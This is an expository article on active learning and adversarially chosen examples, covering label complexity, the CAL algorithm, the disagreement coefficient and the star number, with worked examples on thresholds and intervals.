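# Active learning and adversarially chosen examples as ways to reduce the feedback a model needs

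## Labels, random sampling and the cost of feedback

In supervised learning, a program fits a model to examples that come with answers. Each answer, called a label, is one unit of feedback on one example, such as the correct class of an image, a verdict of safe or unsafe on a chatbot's reply, or a choice between two replies. Developers usually collect labels on examples drawn at random. Once a model works fairly well, most of those labels match the answers it already gives.

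Two families of methods choose examples instead of sampling them at random. In active learning, the learning algorithm picks which examples people should label, based on the labels it has so far. In adversarial selection, a person or a program searches for examples that the current model gets wrong, and the model then trains on them. Both aim to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels.

Labelling can be expensive. ImageNet, the image collection that drove much of the progress in computer vision during the 2010s, contains roughly 15 million labelled images in 22,000 categories. Labelling them took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years, according to Zhu's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023). Those annotators only had to say what each picture showed. Judging whether a long medical answer is dangerous takes longer and requires a doctor.

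### The learning problem

The usual theory of the subject goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning and to earlier work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. In this theory, inputs come from an unknown probability distribution. The learner chooses from a set of candidate models, called the model class, such as all neural networks with one fixed architecture. A model's error is the probability that it mislabels a new input from the same distribution.

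The target error ε is the highest error rate the model may have, and the failure probability δ is the highest allowed chance that an unlucky sample makes the learner miss that target. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner must reach an error of at most 1% in at least 95% of runs. A method's label complexity is the number of labels it needs to do this.

Passive learning means learning from labelled examples drawn independently at random. In the most common form of active learning, the learner starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples and requests labels for examples it selects, one at a time. *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) measures the success of active learning against the number of labels passive learning would need to reach the same accuracy.

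That number depends on how flexible the model class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line, for example, label everything to the right of some cut-off "yes". A threshold can give a single point either label, but no threshold labels the left of two points "yes" and the right one "no", so d = 1. Intervals, which label everything between two end points "yes", can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points "yes", "no", "yes", so d = 2. Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that a class is learnable from random examples, whatever their distribution, exactly when d is finite.

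It also matters whether any candidate model is right. In the realizable setting, some model in the class makes no errors. The agnostic setting doesn't assume this. The best model in the class has an error ν, which may be well above zero, and the learner tries to come within ε of it. Most feedback on language models belongs to the agnostic setting, because people who compare two chatbot replies often disagree and no model can match them all.

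### How many random labels are enough

In the realizable setting, passive learning needs on the order of d/ε labels, plus a smaller term, ln(1/δ)/ε, to reach the required confidence. The factor 1/ε arises because a candidate with error above ε agrees with each random label with probability at most 1 − ε, so it takes roughly 1/ε labels to rule it out. The known upper bounds had an extra logarithmic factor for decades, until *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) removed it.

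In the agnostic setting, random sampling needs on the order of dν/ε² + d/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors (Hanneke and Yang, 2014, *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*). The ε² term comes from sampling noise. To tell a model with error ν from one with error ν + ε, the learner must estimate error rates to within about ε. An estimate from n labels has a standard error of about √(ν/n), so n must be about ν/ε².

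The difference is large in practice. With d = 10, and ignoring constants and the confidence term, the realizable formula gives 1,000 labels at ε = 1%, and the agnostic formula with ν = 5% gives 6,000. Reducing ε to 0.1% raises the realizable figure 10 times, to 10,000, and the agnostic figure 85 times, to 510,000.

These baselines are now well established. The simplest method, which outputs whichever candidate makes the fewest mistakes on the training labels, is slightly worse than optimal in the agnostic setting. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, proved that any method restricted to outputting one of the candidates can have an excess error too large by a factor of √ln(1/ν), and they gave a method that avoids this penalty for nearly all values of ν. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, gave a learner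 that matches the lower bound at every ν, up to a constant factor. The constant in their theorem is 200 million, so the formulas describe how label counts grow but can't be used to set a labelling budget.

Even if careful annotators give every example one fixed, correct label, a passive learner may still need a number of labels that grows as 1/ε² when no model in its class fits them all. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) show that the rate depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two candidates can disagree. When K is finite, the number of labels grows as 1/ε, with a leading factor of about K^(1/3)·d^(2/3). When K is infinite, it grows as 1/ε². Even the class of thresholds on a line has infinite diameter, because two thresholds disagree on a whole stretch of points.

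### A limit that applies to every chooser

n yes-or-no labels can form at most 2ⁿ different patterns, no matter how someone picks the examples. A learner that follows a fixed procedure outputs one model for each pattern, so it can tell apart at most 2ⁿ candidates. With twenty labels, it can single out one model from at most about a million.

*Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries* (Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis, 1990) calculates how many questions a learner needs if it can ask any yes-or-no question, including ones no annotator could answer, such as whether the correct model lies in the first half of a list. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of models such that every candidate in the class is within ε of one of them. When the learner knows the distribution of inputs, log₂ N(ε) questions, rounded up, are necessary and sufficient for a deterministic method. Allowing the learner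 to fail half the time saves only about one question, apart from a small loosening of ε. The paper compares this with a bound for passive learning of (32/ε)·ln(N(ε/2)/δ) examples, where δ is the allowed probability of failure, and concludes that the freedom to ask any question gains little beyond removing the factor of 1/ε.

Choosing which examples to label can therefore reduce the 1/ε factor in the realizable baseline, but not the factor d. A class of VC dimension d produces 2ᵈ different labellings of some set of d points, and separating them takes d answers. Hanneke and Yang list d among the lower bounds that hold for every active learner. For thresholds, which have d = 1, binary search reduces the number of labels needed from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), as Wang and Dughmi note in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026). When d is very large, a learner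 needs many labels even if it chooses its examples perfectly.

The limit applies to answers with two possible values. If each label has k options, n labels can separate up to kⁿ candidates. The limit also does not directly cover counterexamples, which are inputs that someone searched for and on which the current model fails, because a counterexample is not a yes-or-no answer.

A learner can use n yes/no answers to pick out one of 2ⁿ candidates only if each answer splits the remaining candidates evenly. When a model is already good, labels on random inputs split them far less evenly. If the model is wrong on one input in 100,000, the label on a random input gives on average at most 0.00018 bits of information beyond the model's own prediction, while an answer equally likely to be yes or no gives one bit. It therefore takes more than 5,000 random labels to gain one bit.

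### The arithmetic of rare failures

Random sampling needs many labels to find rare failures. If a model fails with probability p on each input, the chance that n random inputs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). Setting this to 5%, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, gives n = ln 20 / p, or about 3/p. If p is one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 labels.

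The tester can expect to find three failures for that outlay. Collecting a hundred, a modest training set, would take ten million labels on average. A test of 10,000 random inputs, which many developers would consider thorough, has slightly less than a one in ten chance of finding a failure. Yet the same model would fail about 10,000 times in a billion requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from this mismatch between small tests and large deployments. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model responds with a given unwanted behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and they use that growth to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. Developers can use such a forecast to anticipate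 failures, but it does not supply the failing examples to train on.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, AAAI 2026) proves a worst-case result about agents who must agree on an objective over D possible states, but can only evaluate the objective at individual states and sample from one another's prior beliefs. For any sampling-tree protocol, some priors force the agents to take a number of samples exponential in D. Nayebi concludes that finite samples under-cover rare high-loss states and that oversight should target safety-critical states. The bound assumes a finite state space and a pair of priors built to be hard, so it doesn't establish how bad under-coverage usually is.

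If a search procedure finds inputs on which the model fails one time in a hundred, labelling 300 of them gives the same 95% chance of seeing at least one failure as labelling 300,000 random inputs. But the tester can't tell from these labels alone how often the model fails in use, because the search favours inputs that are more likely to cause failures.

### Who chose the example

Suppose an annotator marks a chatbot's reply "unsafe" because it explains how to make a poison. The developer's conclusion should depend on how that reply was chosen for labeling.

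If only one reply in a random sample of 1,000 is labelled as having a particular fault, that label also helps estimate how common the fault is. The best estimate is about one reply in a thousand. The passive-learning baselines apply to whatever the model learns from the sample.

An example that the learner picked for labelling was probably one the model was unsure about, so the label reduces that uncertainty. The learner may choose inputs from a pool or compose its own. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies requests for labels on composed inputs as membership queries. For some concept classes, composing inputs requires far fewer labels than choosing from a pool, but Wang and Dughmi note that the composed inputs can be unnatural and hard for a person to interpret. In both cases, a selection rule that relies on the model's own uncertainty misses inputs on which the model is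 confident but wrong.

A helpful searcher can find those inputs. The searcher may be a red team (people or models assigned to find inputs on which a system fails), an attack algorithm, or the idealised teacher in Angluin's equivalence queries, who looks at a proposed model and either approves it or returns a counterexample. A failure found this way proves that the fault exists and gives training something to correct, but it doesn't show how common the fault is. If the search finds nothing, that is reassuring only to the extent that the searcher was skilled and thorough.

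A hostile party may have sent the reply to damage the model, using either a false label or a true label on a misleading example. The standard version of this threat in learning theory is malicious noise, in which an adversary replaces some fraction of the training examples with anything it likes. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) states that a learner aiming for error ε can withstand a corrupted fraction of order ε at most. If the target error is 1%, an adversary who controls a few examples in every hundred can therefore defeat any method. The agnostic setting is milder because its examples still come independently from one distribution, however badly they fit the model class.

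### Four costs

Saving labels usually means spending something else. Apart from labels, the costs are unlabelled data, search effort and computation.

Theorists tend to treat unlabelled data as free. Hanneke and Yang assume an inexhaustible supply and say they expect their methods to use a lot of it. This assumption is reasonable for web images but much less so for records of a rare disease. Yet a learner can't do without unlabelled data altogether. Kulkarni and colleagues proved that a learner that gets only yes-or-no answers, with no random examples and no knowledge of the distribution, can learn only finite model classes. This makes it weaker than an ordinary passive learner, because it can't find out which inputs matter.

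Search effort is the time a red team spends or the number of attempts an attack algorithm makes. Computation is used to retrain the model after new labels arrive and to score the whole pool when choosing which labels to request next. It can also replace human labels. For example, an automatic checker might catch every real failure and raise a false alarm on one good reply in a thousand. If it checked 300,000 random replies from the model with the one-in-100,000 fault, it would flag about 303, of which three are real failures. People would then label 303 replies instead of 300,000. If the checker misses some kinds of failure, more computation won't reveal them.

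Whether searching for failures is better than random sampling depends mostly on how often the model fails. If it fails at a rate p, random sampling requires an average of 1/p labels to find each failure. At a failure rate of one in 20, few red teams could find a failure for the price of 20 labels. At one in 100,000, a search is worthwhile whenever finding and confirming a failure costs less than 100,000 labels.

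## Asking for labels where candidate models disagree

A learner doesn't need to request a label that it can work out from the labels it already has. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) built an algorithm on this idea in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*. The algorithm, later named CAL after their initials, assumes the realizable setting, in which some candidate model fits every label.

Hanneke illustrates the idea with points on a plane. An unknown straight line separates the points labelled "+" from the points labelled "−", and the learner has seen a few labels. Many lines fit those labels. If all of them put a new point on the "−" side, its label must be "−", because the correct line is one of them. The learner has to ask for the label only if the lines disagree.

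### The algorithm

The candidates that fit all the labels so far form the version space, V. The inputs on which at least two members of V give different answers form the disagreement region, DIS(V). In symbols:

V = {h in the model class : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every labelled example (xᵢ, yᵢ)}

DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in V}

CAL starts with the whole model class as V and repeats these steps:

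1. Draw an unlabelled example x at random.
2. Check whether x lies in DIS(V).
3. If it does, request its label and delete from V every candidate that gives x a different answer.
4. If it doesn't, move on without a label, since the candidates in V all give the same answer.

After drawing enough examples, CAL outputs any candidate left in V.

The correct model never leaves V, so whenever all the candidates in V agree on a label, that label is right. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015) point out in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* that, after n examples, V is therefore the same set a passive learner would have after receiving all n labels. CAL gets the same accuracy from the same examples while requesting only some of the labels.

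Let Δ be the probability that a random input falls in the disagreement region. Cohn and colleagues observe that no candidate in V can have an error above Δ, and that Δ is the chance that labelling a random input rules out at least one candidate. If Δ is 1%, a passive learner could have predicted about 99 of its next 100 labels. Cohn and colleagues therefore discard the predictable examples without labelling them, which suits tasks such as speech recognition, where recordings are plentiful but labelling their segments is slow.

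### Thresholds on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct model labels inputs above 0.5 "yes" and those below it "no". The learner must reach an error of at most ε = 0.001 with a failure probability of at most δ = 0.05.

A passive learner picks any cut-off that fits its labels. Its error can exceed ε = 0.001 only if no example fell between 0.499 and 0.5, or none fell between 0.5 and 0.501. Each of these has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ after n examples, so the chance of failure is at most 2(1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls to 0.05 after about 3,700 labelled examples.

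An active learner can draw the same 3,700 examples without labels, put them in order and run a binary search. It requests the label of the middle example. If the label is "yes", the cut-off lies to the left, and if not, to the right. The cut-off could fall in 3,701 places among the examples, and each label halves the number that remain, so twelve labels are enough (2¹² is 4,096). The learner ends up with the same range of possible cut-offs as the passive learner, so the same guarantee applies.

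CAL does nearly as well without sorting the inputs. For thresholds, V consists of the cut-offs between the largest input labelled "no" and the smallest labelled "yes". If these are 0.42 and 0.57, CAL skips a new input at 0.8, because every cut-off in V labels it "yes". It requests a label for an input at 0.55, and a "yes" moves the upper limit down to 0.55. CAL therefore requests a label only when the new input is closer to the true cut-off than every earlier input on the same side. The kth input on one side has a 1/k chance of being the closest so far. With about 1,850 inputs on each side, the expected number of requests is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,850), or about 16.

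The same calculation for other target errors, with δ = 0.05 throughout, gives these numbers of labels:

| Target error ε | Passive learning | CAL (average) | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 370 | 12 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 3,700 | 16 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 37,000 | 21 | 16 |

Each tenfold cut in the error multiplies the number of labels the passive learner needs by ten, but adds only about five to the number CAL needs. Binary search relies on the natural order of thresholds. CAL's rule doesn't use that order and applies to any model class, though the saving varies widely between classes.

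### The disagreement coefficient

CAL saves labels only if the disagreement region shrinks as the remaining candidates become more accurate, and it may not. For example, if a thousand candidates are each wrong on only 0.1% of inputs, but a different 0.1% for each, their disagreement region covers every input.

The standard measure of this effect comes from Hanneke's *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning*, published in 2007. Let h* be the best model in the class, and define the distance between two models as the probability that they give different answers on a random input. Let B(h*, r) be the set of candidates within distance r of h*. The disagreement coefficient is

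θ = sup over r > 0 of P[DIS(B(h*, r))] / r

In the realizable setting, a candidate's distance from h* equals its error. So if every remaining candidate has error at most r, the disagreement region has probability at most θr.

For the threshold at 0.5, suppose r = 0.01. The candidates within that distance have cut-offs between 0.49 and 0.51. At least two of them disagree about each input in that range. The range has a probability of 0.02, and dividing by r gives a ratio of 2. The ratio is the same for any r up to 0.5. For larger r, the region can't extend past the ends of the interval, so the ratio falls. The coefficient is therefore 2.

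For linear classifiers in d dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin, with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, θ grows as √d. For intervals on a line, θ grows without limit as the correct interval gets narrower. Many authors therefore take the supremum only over r above ε, since the learner can stop once it reaches that error. Zhang notes in *Active Learning with Connections to Confidence-rated Prediction* that this version lies between 1 and 1/ε outside degenerate cases. When it equals 1/ε, the theory does not guarantee any saving over passive learning.

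The coefficient depends on the correct model and the distribution of inputs. A developer who knows neither can't calculate it in advance, except where a bound holds for every possible correct model, as it does for thresholds.

### Why each halving of the error costs about the same

In the realizable setting, CAL needs on the order of θ·d·log(1/ε) labels, up to further logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension and θ is the disagreement coefficient. When θ is a small constant, this replaces the factor 1/ε in the passive baseline with log(1/ε), an exponential reduction.

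In *Active Learning*, Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) prove a bound of this kind for a finite model class, using a version of CAL that works in rounds. In each round, the learner draws inputs until k of them have fallen in the disagreement region. It requests labels for those k inputs and deletes every candidate that got any of them wrong. The proof shows that, with high probability, each round at least halves Δ, the probability that an input falls in the disagreement region.

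Suppose a round in the threshold example, where θ = 2, starts with Δ at 8%. A candidate counts as bad if its error is above Δ/(2θ), which is 2% here. Since the correct model is in V, every candidate in V agrees with it outside the disagreement region and can make errors only inside. A bad candidate is therefore wrong on more than a quarter of the inputs in the region (more than 2% out of 8%). In general, the fraction is more than 1/(2θ).

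Each label from the region therefore has at least a one in four chance of eliminating any given bad candidate, so the chance that the candidate survives k labels is at most (3/4)ᵏ. If k is large enough, the round very probably removes all the bad candidates, leaving only those with errors of at most 2%. By the definition of θ, the disagreement region of the remaining candidates has a probability of at most 2 × 2%, or 4%, half of what it was.

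The learner stops when Δ falls to ε, because no remaining candidate can then have an error above ε. This takes n = log₂(1/ε) rounds, rounded up. If the class contains |H| candidates, k = 2θ·ln(n|H|/δ) labels per round keep the total chance of failure below δ. For 1,000 evenly spaced cut-offs, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 49 labels in each of 10 rounds, or 490 in total. A similar argument gives about 9,900 labels for passive learning. Halving ε adds one round for the active learner and doubles the passive learner's total.

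An infinite class of VC dimension d can produce only about mᵈ different labellings of m unlabelled examples. The learner can treat each labelling as a single candidate, which replaces ln|H| with roughly d·ln m and gives the bound its factor of d.

Tosh's slides, *Active learning*, give a second proof, which follows CAL through its stream of examples. After t examples, CAL has the same version space as a passive learner with t labels, so every remaining candidate has an error of at most about d·log(t)/t. The chance that CAL requests the next label is at most θ times that error bound. Adding up these chances over n examples gives an expected total of at most about θ·d·log²(n) label requests. CAL requests most of its labels early and fewer as it goes on, although it keeps drawing unlabelled examples.

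CAL does not reduce the number of unlabelled examples needed, which is on the order of d/ε, as in passive learning. General-purpose formulas can give sample sizes far larger than necessary. Zhang presents CAL with an explicit sample size that works for any class and distribution. For thresholds with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 1.7 million unlabelled examples, although 3,700 would be enough.

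The label bound can also be loose. In the threshold example, the round-by-round formula gives 490 labels, but CAL needs 16 on average. Wiener and colleagues found that bounds based on θ are sometimes too high by a factor of the VC dimension. They replace θ with the size of the smallest subset of the labelled examples that gives the same version space as the full set. For thresholds, this subset has at most two examples, the "no" and the "yes" nearest the threshold. CAL's label count is never below the largest size this subset reaches during the run, and with high probability exceeds it by at most logarithmic factors.

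### Testing for disagreement without a list of candidates

Most useful model classes are too large for a program to store the version space. The program can still check whether candidates disagree about an input if it has a training procedure that either finds a model with no errors on its training data or reports that none exists. It adds the input to its data with the label "yes" and trains, then repeats this with the label "no" instead. If both attempts succeed, two candidates in the version space disagree about the input, and CAL requests the label. If only one succeeds, the program records that label without requesting it.

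CAL needs two training runs for every unlabelled example. In the threshold problem, it would train about 7,400 times to save some 3,700 labels, which is easy for a model with one parameter but impractical for a large neural network. Also, a network flexible enough to fit any labels on its training data could fit either label on every new input, so CAL would request every label.

A test that needs less computation is to train one network and request labels where its output is not close to 0 or 1. Cohn and colleagues consider this rule, counting outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain, and explain why it can fail. The output reflects the uncertainty of one fitted model, and other models that fit the labels equally well may disagree with it elsewhere. Standard training also tends to produce sharp boundaries, with outputs near 0 or 1 even where there is no training data.

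In their example, the correct answer is "yes" in two separate areas, but the initial random sample includes no "yes" from the right-hand area, so the network confidently outputs "no" there. After ten rounds of requests, all the new labels had gone to the left-hand area and the network still missed the other one. Their own method approximates the version space with two networks. One answers "yes" on as few inputs as the labels allow and the other on as many as possible, and the learner requests labels where the two differ. On three problems, they report significantly better accuracy on new inputs than with random examples.

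Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* shows that even unlimited labels may not correct this kind of mistake. In the example, the inputs form four groups on a line, containing 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. A small random sample probably comes entirely from the two large groups. A learner that always requests the label of the point nearest its current cut-off then requests labels from only one of the small groups. It settles on a cut-off with a 5% error, although the best cut-off has an error of 2.5%. No cut-off fits this data perfectly, so CAL itself doesn't apply, but agnostic versions of it avoid this problem by keeping every cut-off between the two large groups under consideration.

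### The cost of a mild rule

Dasgupta calls CAL "mellow" because it requests a label whenever there is any disagreement. It treats an input on which one candidate in a million disagrees with the rest the same as one that splits the candidates in half. More aggressive rules search for the inputs whose labels would be most informative.

*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives an example of how much the choice of inputs to label can matter. It has 1,024 numbered candidates and 1,024 ordinary inputs. Each candidate outputs "yes" on only one ordinary input, a different one for each candidate. On ten further inputs, a candidate's outputs give its number in binary. Labels for those ten inputs identify the correct candidate, whereas a "no" label on an ordinary input eliminates only one.

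At the start, the candidates disagree about all 1,034 inputs. CAL takes them in random order, so it reaches a binary input only about once in 103 requests. Price and Zhou show that, with N candidates, disagreement-based methods sample essentially at random for roughly the first N/log N requests, even though about log N labels would be enough.

The gap is smaller in more ordinary problems. For linear classifiers through the origin with inputs spread over a sphere, Zhang's label bounds are proportional to d^(3/2)·log(1/ε) for CAL and d·log(1/ε) for methods that split the candidates more evenly, a tenfold difference in 100 dimensions.

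A mild learner also saves few labels at first, because the candidate models disagree about almost every input. Dasgupta ran an agnostic version of CAL on a ten-dimensional problem in which the best linear classifier had an error of 5%. It requested fewer than 70 labels from a stream of 500 examples. It did no better than random labelling until the error fell to about 8%, but after 50 labels it was as accurate as random labelling was after about 500. These are best-case figures, because the experiment used the best classifier, which a real learner wouldn't know, to keep the version space as small as possible.

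### Rules that query part of the region

Query by committee is one way to request fewer labels for inputs on which few candidates disagree with the rest. For each input, the learner picks two candidates at random from the version space and requests a label only if they disagree. In the example with 1,024 candidates, the two disagree on a given binary input half the time and on a given ordinary input about 0.2% of the time, so about five of every seven early requests go to binary inputs. Drawing candidates at random from the version space can be difficult for large classes.

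A learner training a linear classifier can request labels only for inputs within a certain distance of its current decision boundary, and shrink that distance as the classifier becomes more accurate. Zhang reports that this method needs close to the fewest labels possible. The guarantee requires the inputs to follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction.

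*Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2014) gives a rule for choosing which labels to request that works for any model class and any data distribution. It uses a predictor that can output "yes", "no" or "don't know". For every candidate in the version space, the probability that the predictor outputs a definite answer different from the candidate's must be at most a small η. The predictor outputs "don't know" as rarely as this limit allows, and the learner requests labels only where it does so.

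In the same example, such a predictor can answer "no" on all 1,024 ordinary inputs, and each candidate disagrees with it on only one of them. If all 1,034 inputs are equally likely, the probability of drawing that one input is just under 0.1%. With η = 0.1%, the predictor needs to abstain on at most the ten binary inputs, and the learner requests labels only for those. With η = 0, the predictor could not contradict any remaining candidate, so it would have to abstain on every input where the candidates disagree, just as CAL requests a label for every such input.

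Each round of the algorithm halves the target error and sets η to 1/64 of the current target. In the realizable setting, a round in which the predictor abstains on a fraction φ of inputs needs about φ·d/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors. CAL's count has the same form, with the probability of the whole disagreement region in place of φ. Since φ is generally smaller, Zhang and Chaudhuri's bound is better.

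The obstacle is computation, because the learner finds the predictor by solving a linear program with one constraint for each way the candidates can label the unlabelled sample. With d = 10 and 10,000 unlabelled examples, there could be about 10³⁴ constraints.

Huang, Langford, Schapire and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning*, present an algorithm called Active Cover. For each input in the disagreement region, it decides at random whether to request a label, with a probability that depends on the input. A label requested with probability 1/4 counts four times in training, and this weighting keeps the estimate of each candidate's error correct on average across the region. Small probabilities make the estimates noisy, so the algorithm chooses the lowest probabilities that keep the noise within a set limit for every candidate. It finds them by calling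 an ordinary training procedure, without listing the candidates.

An earlier method, Oracular CAL, requests every label in the disagreement region. Active Cover's optimization allows that option too, so its solution never requires more requests than Oracular CAL would make in the same region. The general label bound for Active Cover still contains θ, so it doesn't reflect the full advantage over CAL. Huang and colleagues also ran the first broad experimental comparison of efficient agnostic methods. Active learning usually did better than passive learning, but the size of the gain depended on careful tuning.

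### A guarantee relative to the best possible learner

A bound that depends on θ shows how one algorithm performs, but not whether another could need far fewer labels. Price and Zhou compare their algorithm with the best possible one for the same model class and input distribution. If the best algorithm needs m* labels, theirs needs on the order of m*·log|H|, where |H| is the number of candidates. With a million candidates, log₂|H| is about 20, so the bound is about 20 times the minimum, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

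The idea is easiest to follow when the labels have no noise. The learner gives every candidate equal weight and requests the label of the input on which the minority answer has the most support. It deletes the candidates that were wrong and repeats. If some algorithm can find the correct candidate with m labels, then on some input the minority must hold at least 1/(10m) of the weight. Otherwise, m answers that all went with the majority would eliminate less than a tenth of the candidates, and the algorithm couldn't determine which of the rest was correct. Each label the learner requests therefore removes at least a 1/(10m) share of the candidates, whichever answer comes back. After about m·log|H| labels, only the correct candidate remains.

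That argument goes back to Dasgupta in 2004. Price and Zhou extend it to the agnostic setting with two changes. They reduce the weight of candidates that get a label wrong instead of deleting them, and they choose at random among many informative inputs so that an adversary can't predict which labels to corrupt.

Price and Zhou's guarantee requires the target excess error ε to be at least a constant multiple of the best model's error. The guarantee is relative to the best algorithm for error levels that differ by constant factors. The learner must know the distribution of inputs and be able to request a label for any input, and they leave open how well the result carries over to a limited pool. The running time grows polynomially with the number of candidates and the number of possible inputs, which rules out direct use on neural networks.

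They also prove that polynomial-time algorithms cannot avoid the factor of log|H| unless P = NP. For some constant c > 0, finding a strategy that always stays within c·log|H| times the minimum number of labels is NP-hard, even when every label is correct.

The proof starts from the set cover problem, which is to find the smallest collection of sets that together include every item on a list. The connection is clearest when the correct candidate outputs "no" for every input. Each label then eliminates the candidates that output "yes" for that input, and the learner needs the smallest group of inputs that together eliminate all the other candidates. A learner with unlimited computing time could compare every possible strategy and use the best one without requesting extra labels.

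## Model classes for which choosing labels saves little

For thresholds on a line, an active learner needs only a few extra labels for each tenfold cut in the error. Switching to intervals, which output "yes" only between two end points, removes most of that saving. The VC dimension rises only from 1 to 2, which makes little difference to a passive learner, but an active learner may need a hundred times as many labels as for thresholds.

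### Searching for a short interval

Suppose the pool contains 1,000 equally likely inputs in a row, and the correct interval covers exactly one of them, so there are 1,000 candidate positions. Each "no" label the learner receives rules out only one position and doesn't indicate whether the interval lies to the left or the right. With thresholds, a "no" would rule out every cut-off on one side of the input.

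A model that answers "no" everywhere has an error of 0.1%. To do better, the learner must find the one "yes" input. If that input is equally likely to be anywhere, the learner finds it within m labels with probability m/1,000, and a guess at the end adds another 1/1,000. Succeeding in 95% of runs therefore takes 949 labels. A passive learner needs about 3,000 because its random draws often repeat inputs. With 10,000 inputs and a target error ten times smaller, both numbers are about ten times larger. The active learner still saves about two thirds of the labels, but the number of labels grows as 1/ε for both learners.

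### The star number

Hanneke and Yang measure this kind of difficulty with the star number, s. It is the largest number of inputs x₁, …, xₛ for which the class contains models h₀, h₁, …, hₛ, where each hᵢ with i ≥ 1 differs from h₀ on xᵢ and agrees with it on the other listed inputs. If there is no largest number, s is infinite.

For intervals, the base model can be an interval that misses all the listed inputs, and hᵢ can be a short interval that contains xᵢ and none of the others. This works for any number of inputs, so s is infinite. For thresholds, s = 2. With one input on each side of the cut-off, moving the cut-off past either input changes only that input's label. With three inputs, at least two are on the same side, and moving the cut-off past the farther one also changes the label of the nearer one.

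The star number is at least the VC dimension and can be far larger. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 and every interval must be at least w wide, the star number is about 2/w. For w = 0.01, it is between 200 and 202.

In the realizable setting, Hanneke and Yang prove that learning a class with star number s to a target error ε takes at least on the order of min(s, 1/ε) labels and at most on the order of s·log(1/ε), in the worst case over correct models in the class and distributions of inputs. As ε shrinks, the number of labels therefore grows as log(1/ε) if s is finite, but at least as fast as 1/ε, as in passive learning, if s is infinite. If s is large but finite, the number still grows at least as fast as 1/ε until the target error falls below about 1/s.

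The lower bound generalises the search for an interval. If the inputs x₁, …, xₛ are equally likely and every label so far matches the base model, any unlabelled input could still be the one on which the correct model differs.

A halving algorithm that Tibor Hegedűs published in 1995, and that Wang and Dughmi discuss, helps explain why a finite star number s is enough for a large saving. For any proposed labelling of the pool, the learner can find a set of at most s inputs on which no more than one labelling in the class matches the proposal. In each round, the learner proposes the majority vote of the remaining candidates on every input and requests the labels for such a set. If they all match the proposal, only one candidate is left. If one differs, at least half of the candidates were wrong on that input, and the learner deletes them. In the earlier threshold example, with 3,701 possible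 cut-offs and s = 2, this takes at most 24 labels, compared with 12 for binary search.

Hanneke and Yang also show that s equals the largest value of the disagreement coefficient θ over all correct models and input distributions.

A worst case over distributions can overstate how many labels are needed. In Price and Zhou's example, labels for ten special inputs were enough to identify the correct one of 1,024 candidates. The star number of that class is still at least 1,023, because a distribution might give those ten inputs zero probability, so that they never appear in the pool.

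### Linear classifiers in two dimensions

Linear classifiers on a plane also have an infinite star number. Place 1,000 points evenly around a circle. For each point, some straight line separates it from the other 999, and another line leaves all the points on the same side. Linear classifiers can therefore produce every labelling from the interval example, and a learner that can only request labels for points in the pool may have to request nearly all of them. The same construction works in higher dimensions, and a similar one works for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. Hanneke and Yang note that most classes that interest learning theorists are hard in this sense.

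The difficulty depends on lines that cut off very few points. A boundary that has to pass through the centre of the circle always leaves about half of the points on each side, so it can't isolate one. This is why θ is only about √d in the earlier example with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. The saving there comes from restricting both the class and the distribution.

### Classes that can fit any labels

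CAL does worst when the model class can label the pool in every possible way. Whatever labels the learner already has, some model that fits them predicts "yes" on a given unlabelled input and another predicts "no". The input therefore stays in the disagreement region until the learner requests its label, so CAL requests every label in the pool.

If every labelling is equally likely, no rule for selecting inputs does better than random choice, because the labels on some inputs carry no information about the rest. With k labels from a pool of n inputs, the learner is right on those k and, on average, on half of the others, so its expected error on the pool is (n − k)/(2n). Reducing the expected error to 1% on a pool of 10,000 inputs takes 9,800 labels.

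Large neural networks come close to this case. *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) builds on a known result for networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The VC dimension of such a network is the size of the largest pool of inputs it can label in every possible way. With W adjustable parameters in L layers, it is at least on the order of W·L·log(W/L), so for a network with a million parameters it is roughly a million inputs or more.

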